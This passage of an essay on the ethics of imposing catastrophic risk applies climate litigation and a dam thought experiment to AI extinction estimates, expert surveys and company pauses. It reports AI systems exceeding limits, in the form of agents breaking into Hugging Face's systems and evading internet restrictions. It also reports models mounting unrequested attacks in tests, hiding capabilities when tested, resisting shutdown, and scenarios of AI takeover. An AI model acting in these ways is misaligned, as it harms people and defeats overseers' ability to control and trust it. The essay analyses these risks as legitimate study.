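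The judges also addressed the knowledge condition. They thought RWE could have recognised the danger by the mid-1960s, whether or not anybody there had read the relevant papers, because a large energy company has to follow the international scientific literature in its field. They treated its alleged 0.38 percent share of industrial carbon dioxide emissions as significant because it was more than a tenth of the largest emitter's share. Comparing each contributor with the others instead of with the total is an answer to the problem of many hands. In reaching these conclusions, the judges assumed that Lliuya's account of the facts was true. According to Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025), they never assessed the science that links particular emissions to particular dangers.

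A low probability doesn't always defeat a claim once the harm has happened. The judgment cites a 1955 decision that accepted a vaccination as the legal cause of a death, even though the chance of such a death had been below 0.01 percent. A person in Lliuya's position may therefore be unable to make an emitter pay for protection beforehand but still have a claim for the damage afterwards. Relying on a later claim is reasonable when the harm is 20 centimetres of water in a house, but useless for the valley, because the great flood would kill everyone who could sue.

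Residents who asked a court to stop Release would surely have a strong case under the Hamm test, since their lives would be at a 37.5 percent risk over ten years. The outcome for Repair is less clear. Its risk of 1 percent per decade is about 3 percent over 30 years, which is low, but the judges stressed that Lliuya's case was mainly about property and that a lower probability is enough when lives are threatened.

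### When nothing happens

Clara may still have to defend herself even though her valley stayed dry. Twenty people drowned while she waited, and their relatives know who they were, but nobody can identify anyone the repairs saved. A critic could call the forecast alarmist because the predicted flood never came.

Ten dry years in Clara's valley are almost no evidence that the simulation was right about the original system, because the repaired one had about a 99 percent chance of a dry decade either way. So despite having taken precautions, Clara should still give the simulation roughly the even chance she gave it at the start. Ben gambled, and his dry decade reduced that probability to 24 percent, which gives him evidence that the danger was exaggerated.

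Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread the date. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax. Their best argument was that countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Defenders of the work replied that those countries had benefited from repairs made by software suppliers elsewhere, and the low number of failures was consistent with both explanations.

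In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with spending on natural disasters and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. Officials who care about their careers may therefore have an incentive to neglect preparation and spend generously on relief.

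Clara can recover some of the missing evidence if she kept a copy of the original software and fed it the readings from the real dams, without letting it control the gates. If the software would have held back too much water in a storm in the sixth year, the engineers can show the relatives which gates it would have kept shut and how high the reservoir would have risen. If it would have handled all ten years safely, that is evidence against the simulation, and the next official with a similar forecast should know about it before she orders a delay.

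## The 70 percent estimate for AI, worked through

The best-known 70 percent estimate for real AI is the personal judgement of Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and forecast AI progress there. In June 2024, after he had left, the New York Times (in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald) published his estimate of a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would "destroy or catastrophically harm humanity". People in the field call such a number a "p(doom)". No simulation produced the estimate, so nobody can rerun one to look for mistakes, as the officials in the valley can.

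Kokotajlo repeated the figure on a podcast in July 2026. The blurb for The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026) presents it as a 70 percent chance of human extinction, but in the recording he treats extinction as only one possible outcome of AI systems taking control. This difference changes the expected number of deaths. If every catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, a 70 percent chance of catastrophe would mean 5.6 billion expected deaths. If half of the catastrophes instead left everyone alive but permanently powerless, it would mean 2.8 billion, a figure that leaves out the survivors' loss of power.

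Kokotajlo does run something a little like simulations. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded later that month, he describes about 100 tabletop exercises in which people play presidents, company heads and the AIs. Most begin a few months before AI takes over AI research, and they cover about a year. They usually end with AIs that could easily seize power if they were misaligned, meaning their goals differed from the ones their makers intended. But the person playing the AIs decides whether they are misaligned, so counting the games that end in a takeover would mostly measure what the players assumed. Some of the games were also research for *AI 2027*, the scenario that made Kokotajlo widely known, which helps explain why they resemble it.

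The games are better evidence about people. In one of them, the AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, and the players running the companies told them to go faster. This suggests which human decisions to worry about, but not how probable they are.

Kokotajlo's other numbers suggest that the 70 percent depends heavily on such decisions. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), he and his colleagues propose that the United States and China slow AI down under an agreement that each can verify. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. He still sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under this plan, which the interview's summary likens to Russian roulette. He and his co-authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance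 of happening. If the 70 percent is his overall figure, and both percentages refer to the same outcome, then at a 10 percent chance of Plan A the risk without it, *x*, must satisfy

0.70 = 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × *x*

which gives *x* ≈ 0.76. (It is 0.73 if Plan A has a 5 percent chance and 0.84 if it has a 20 percent chance.) On these numbers, adopting the plan would cut the risk by about 60 percentage points. A government that could help to bring the plan about therefore shouldn't treat 70 percent as a fact about its situation, because the figure partly predicts that governments will fail to act.

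### What other experts think

One forecaster's credence is weak evidence on its own, however carefully he formed it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. The survey ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025, and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons, and can then change their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

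The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, on average, if governments and organisations took no new precautions. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for four of the most severe risks.

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
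|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5 percent | 12 percent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 percent | 12 percent |
| Concentration of power | 18 percent | 11 percent |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6 percent | 7 percent |

These numbers can't be combined into an overall probability without knowing how much the risks overlap, which Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. But if the same few events accounted for most of the risks, it might be little more than 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues also warn readers not to infer that the experts expect a catastrophe.

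Their figures also can't confirm or refute Kokotajlo's. A disaster that killed a million people would kill 1 in 8,000 of those alive, and one that caused $100 billion in losses might kill nobody. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, at least 800 million deaths, and produced probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030. They also acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk, may have volunteered because they were worried, and have no record of accurate forecasting.

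Older estimates are mainly of historical interest. In a 2022 tournament held before the release of ChatGPT, the median specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, put it at about 0.4 percent. The two groups had months to exchange arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer.

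Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests one reason such disagreements last. The experts tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all have reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, but people who already find the arguments unconvincing have less reason to study them.

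Experts disagree about timing too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported in June 2026 that the median expert on its newest panel expected artificial general intelligence around 2050, if it comes this century. Kokotajlo thinks there is an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

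The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, since there are no past cases to count and no well-tested theory to derive them from. That is a fair criticism, but as with the dam study, doubting a high estimate doesn't justify a very low one. Take someone who gives Kokotajlo's 70 percent only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and thinks the risk is 1 percent if he is wrong. Correcting for error as in the dam case, she should put the risk at

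0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.079

or about 8 percent. To get down to 1 percent, she would have to be much surer that he is wrong, for example by giving him a 1 in 100 chance of being right and putting the risk at 0.3 percent otherwise. It is therefore worth asking what people ought to do at 70 percent, at 10 and at 1, because informed people hold credences near all three.

### The part that researchers do simulate

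Researchers can simulate one part of the problem by putting an AI system in an artificial setting, such as a copy of a company's network, giving it a task, and counting the runs in which it does something harmful. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a new model with some safeguards switched off carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model.

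Like the share of dam runs that end in a flood, 29.2 percent is a fact about the simulation. To turn it into a probability of real harm, somebody has to estimate how often people will put the model in a similar situation, how often the safeguards will fail, and how often an attack that gets past them will do serious damage. Imagine that people give the model 10 million tasks a year and that 1 in 100,000 of these resembles the test. If safeguards stop 95 percent of the attacks, and 1 in 100 of the rest does serious damage, the expected number of serious incidents a year is

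10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.292 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.015

If 1 in 1,000 tasks resembled the test, the expected number would be about 1.5. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100, although the test result is the same. Such tests are more useful for comparing models. If nothing else differed, the new model would cause between four and five times as many incidents as the earlier one. In practice, people trust more capable models with more tasks, so other things do differ. A serious incident would also fall far short of ending humanity, which would require a further chain of events that nobody has measured.

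A good test result is harder to interpret. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that people kept discovering new capabilities in earlier models for months after release. He also worries that a clever enough model will detect a test and hide what it can do. We would then have to trust the model before we could trust the test, which he considers circular.

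A simple calculation shows how much this matters. An evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model would pass her test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one that can't recognise tests would pass 20 percent of the time. If the model passes, her estimate should fall to about 2.3 percent. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test and also pass 95 percent of the time, her estimate should stay at 10 percent. (Recognising a test might also make a model behave worse than usual, if it can tell that there is no real victim.)

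### From a taxi to an AI company

Writing in August 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5, Häggström starts with an imagined taxi ride. You are with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. You would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

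Like the taxi driver, a company that releases a powerful AI system risks people's lives for a benefit, but Häggström notes three differences. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the possible harm and benefit are both far greater, and the company doesn't ask the people it endangers for consent. He thinks each difference gives the company a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has.

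Häggström is surely right about the failure to ask. The unknown probability is less straightforward, because the true risk could be lower than anyone fears. But he argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. This is fair, because developers choose to create the risk and have the best access to the evidence.

The size of the stakes is the weakest of the three. Sharing a 1 percent risk of death with 8 billion others doesn't make it worse for each person, and the benefits might be much greater than saving five minutes. Someone who would otherwise live another 40 years loses about five months of life expectancy through a 1 percent chance of immediate death. Accepting that loss to cross a bridge sooner would be absurd, but it would be less absurd if the system would cure most cancers. To make up for the risk, the system would have to add the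 following amounts to the lives of those who survive.

| Risk of immediate death | Extra life that survivors would need |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | About 5 months |
| 10 percent | About 4.4 years |
| 70 percent | About 93 years |

These figures leave out what makes extinction worse than many separate deaths, such as the loss of future generations. Even so, they show that Häggström's argument is very strong against taking a 1 percent risk to release one more product, and weaker against taking it to transform medicine.

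Defenders of fast development appeal to benefits of this second kind. About 60 million people die every year, and advanced AI might save many of them. But a delay would only postpone these benefits, so the relevant loss is what people miss while they wait. The most generous assumption is that a safe system would prevent every death from the day of its release. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive, and would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of killing everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points. If that risk is 70 percent, a year of safety work would need to remove only about 1 percent of the danger. The share rises to 7.5 percent if the risk is 10 percent, and to 75 percent if the risk is 1 percent. If the system would prevent only one death in ten, each of these shares is a tenth as large.

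### The Faust parameter

According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue, and put his own at 2 percent. Aaronson would accept that risk because many other dangers threaten humanity, and AI might save us from them.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Aaronson's. If other dangers have a 4 percent chance of destroying humanity this century, and advanced AI would halve that, then humanity's chance of surviving is 96 percent without AI and 0.98 × (1 − *p*) with it, where *p* is the risk from AI. The two are equal when *p* is just over 2 percent, so Aaronson's figure makes sense if his beliefs are close to these assumptions.

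Even if AI removed every other danger, accepting a 10 percent risk from AI would improve our chances only if the other dangers together exceeded 10 percent, and accepting a 70 percent risk would require them to exceed 70 percent. Hardly anyone thinks that nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids together come near that. The argument that AI would protect us from other dangers compares AI only with no AI at all. If a few more years of work would make AI much safer, the other dangers justify going ahead now only if they are likely to strike in those years.

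Häggström declines to name his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If a 2 percent risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's model too. If each release has an independent 2 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. This is 50.3 percent after 34 releases and 49.3 percent after 35, so extinction is more likely than survival from the 35th release on.

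Aaronson can accept this, because he proposed his limit for AI development as a whole. A total risk of 2 percent, shared equally among 35 releases, allows each about 0.06 percent. But no company can keep to a shared total without knowing how much risk the others are taking, so somebody outside the companies has to track the total.

The risks may not be independent either. If the risk depends on whether today's training methods produce trustworthy systems at all, the same answer would apply to every release, and the combined risk from 35 releases might be little more than 2 percent. It would still be rash to count on this. The models released so far have caused no catastrophe, but Häggström attributes this mostly to their limited capabilities, and the methods may fail only when a system becomes powerful enough.

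### Asking eight billion people

A doctor needs the patient's informed consent, and Häggström considers whether AI companies need everyone's. He concludes that the medical rule doesn't apply to them. As with the dam, giving everyone a veto would stop almost any large project, and Hansson wouldn't call an arrangement informed consent if people couldn't opt out.

Häggström proposes democratic consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he thinks we have had none. He adds that even successful AI would transform work and much of the rest of society, so companies would need public agreement even if there were no danger of catastrophe. Voters seem especially far from understanding the risk, and many could hardly have consented to it before September 2026 because they had not heard of it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*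 (2026) describes how millions of people discovered only that month that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, with estimates of 10 or 20 percent and sometimes far higher.

Elections have a further problem that the valley doesn't have, because most of the people at risk can't vote in them. Several of the leading companies are American, and Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If Americans voted to accept a 10 percent risk of extinction, they would be accepting it for everyone else. An agreement among governments would represent more people, though many governments don't represent their own citizens. Majority consent also can't justify every risk that individual consent can. A majority may decide how a country regulates cars, but it is doubtful that it may impose a 10 percent risk of death on a minority who object. It is more plausible that a vote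 is enough when the risk is smaller.

### The theories at 70, 10 and 1 percent

A company could release its system now or work on it for another year, and either choice would put everyone's lives at risk. Assume that the extra year cuts the risk to a tenth, and keep the generous assumption that a safe system would prevent all 60 million deaths a year.

| Approach | 70 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
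|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Wait | Wait | Wait, by a small margin |
| Extra weight on the worst outcomes | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Rights against risk | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Kantian respect | Wait | Wait | Depends on the reason for hurrying |
| Contractualism, one complaint at a time | Wait | Wait | Release |
| Contractualism, adding comparable complaints | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Virtue ethics | Wait | Wait | Depends on how carefully the company has checked |

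At 70 and 10 percent the approaches agree, so someone who is unsure which theory is right can still be confident about the verdict.

At a 1 percent risk, the theories begin to disagree. Waiting reduces the risk by 0.9 percentage points, which saves 72 million lives in expectation, but leads to up to 60 million deaths. If the extra year only halved the risk, it would save 40 million lives in expectation, and someone maximising expected value would release the system without waiting. Under Buchak's rule, with the cautious weighting used for the dam, waiting is worthwhile if it removes at least about 38 percent of the risk, compared with 75 percent under expected value. A rights theorist who thinks causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them could also support waiting when the reduction is smaller.

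Contractualism gives the most surprising verdict. Suppose a patient will die within the year unless the system is released and finds a cure in time, which it has a 5 percent chance of doing. Waiting deprives her of that chance, while releasing the system exposes everybody else to an extra risk of only 0.9 points. Her complaint is the strongest, so a contractualist who compares complaints one at a time must release the system. If the estimated risk were 10 percent, everyone else's complaint would be 9 points and would outweigh hers. The same problem arose with the residents of one street in the valley, and adding up comparable complaints solves it here too, since a 0.9-point risk of death is surely comparable to a 5-point one.

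For a Kantian, much depends on the reason for hurrying. A company hurrying to save dying patients can offer that reason to the people it endangers, but one hurrying to beat a rival can't expect them to accept its reason. It also couldn't want every developer to act as it does, because if each release carried an independent 1 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half after 69 releases.

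None of this shows that AI should be abandoned for good. In the valley, Never is safe from the great flood, but a worldwide ban on advanced AI might not last. Kokotajlo's main objection to shutting down all AI development is that an agreement to do so would probably break down and a race would follow. He says he might change his mind if he became convinced that such an agreement could be stable. Whether it could be is a political question that no ethical theory can settle.

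### What the companies have done

If all the approaches agree at 10 percent, people who put the risk that high have a duty to slow down unless going ahead actually lowers the total danger. Several AI companies have recently said and done things that bear on whether they are meeting this duty.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. As Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing, so the old promise mattered most when a rival was close behind, which is the situation the new policy exempts. The obvious defence is the replacement argument, which requires evidence that a pause would let a more dangerous developer take its place. In Anthropic's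 favour, it changed the promise openly, so others can stop relying on it.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

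OpenAI has paused some of its work more than once. In July, a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, and work in which they use tools, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

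Shelving the release is the closest of these decisions to choosing Repair. OpenAI gave up a launch because of test results, before the public had used the model. The earlier pauses came after something had gone wrong. Responding to incidents is sensible when they are small enough to learn from, but it offers no protection if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover.

These pauses also weaken the common excuse that stopping is impossible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". A company that has stopped for several weeks with rivals close behind has shown that it can stop, though it can still say that a pause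 of several years would put it out of the race, which may well be true.

A leading AI company that calls for a slowdown and carries on in the meantime is more open to a charge of hypocrisy than someone who campaigns for higher taxes without paying extra. One person's extra payment would make almost no difference, but the company's own systems may account for a large share of the danger. The company should at least take the precautions that are useful even if nobody else takes them, such as stronger tests and outside evaluators. It should also say what evidence would make it stop.

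The experts in the Delphi study assigned responsibility in a similar way. They thought developers of general-purpose AI and AI governance bodies were the most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks, while users and the wider public were the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough. A developer that slows down bears the loss itself, while other people get most of the added safety.

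### What a public warning does to later excuses

A company head who has publicly put a high probability on catastrophe can't plead ignorance afterwards, because the statement satisfies the knowledge condition for blame. Amodei said in September 2025 that he saw a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". If he meant it and his company's work then caused a catastrophe, nobody could call it mere negligence, and the only remaining question would be whether the risk was justified. An executive who gives such a number without meaning it, perhaps to make the product sound powerful, has misled the public about a matter of life and death.

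Having warned people isn't much of a defence either. A warning isn't consent, whether it comes from a notice put up in the valley or from an AI executive, and people can't move away from a risk that covers the whole planet.

Investors do have a choice, and the law requires companies to warn them. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a public share offering. In September, Semafor asked in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would describe the end of civilisation as a risk to shareholders. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October, according to Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*. According to Hamamoto's *Don't misread what the 70% means* (2026), the risks discussed in the prospectus include AI systems that resist being shut down or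 detect when they are being tested, models that left a test environment and reached real systems, and the limits of insurance.

Such statements weaken investors' complaints against the company but strengthen the public's. An investor who reads about these risks and buys shares anyway will find it hard to complain later that the company hid them. A member of the public who never bought shares has not accepted the risks, and can use the same statements as evidence that the company knew about them.

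However, a company should not be blamed more just because it was honest. If publishing a 10 percent estimate gets a company into more trouble than never making one, lawyers will advise every company not to estimate the risk. An inquiry should therefore ask what each company could easily have found out. A developer that avoided studying the danger is like the official who left the report unopened, and it has no better excuse than a developer that published its estimate and went ahead.

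A developer that has stated a high risk can still defend itself, but only by what it did next. It would need to show that it had good evidence that stopping would have left the world in more danger, that it took the precautions available to it, and that it said in advance what would make it stop and kept to that. A record of all this from before the outcome was known would also help, for the same reason a dated forecast helps Dan.

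Public warnings also limit the excuses governments can give. Before September 2026, a minister might have said that estimates of human extinction were a matter for specialists and that nobody had told her about them. Now that the people building AI systems have asked governments to restrain the whole field, a minister who does nothing needs a reason to think that they are wrong or that the restraints would do more harm than good.
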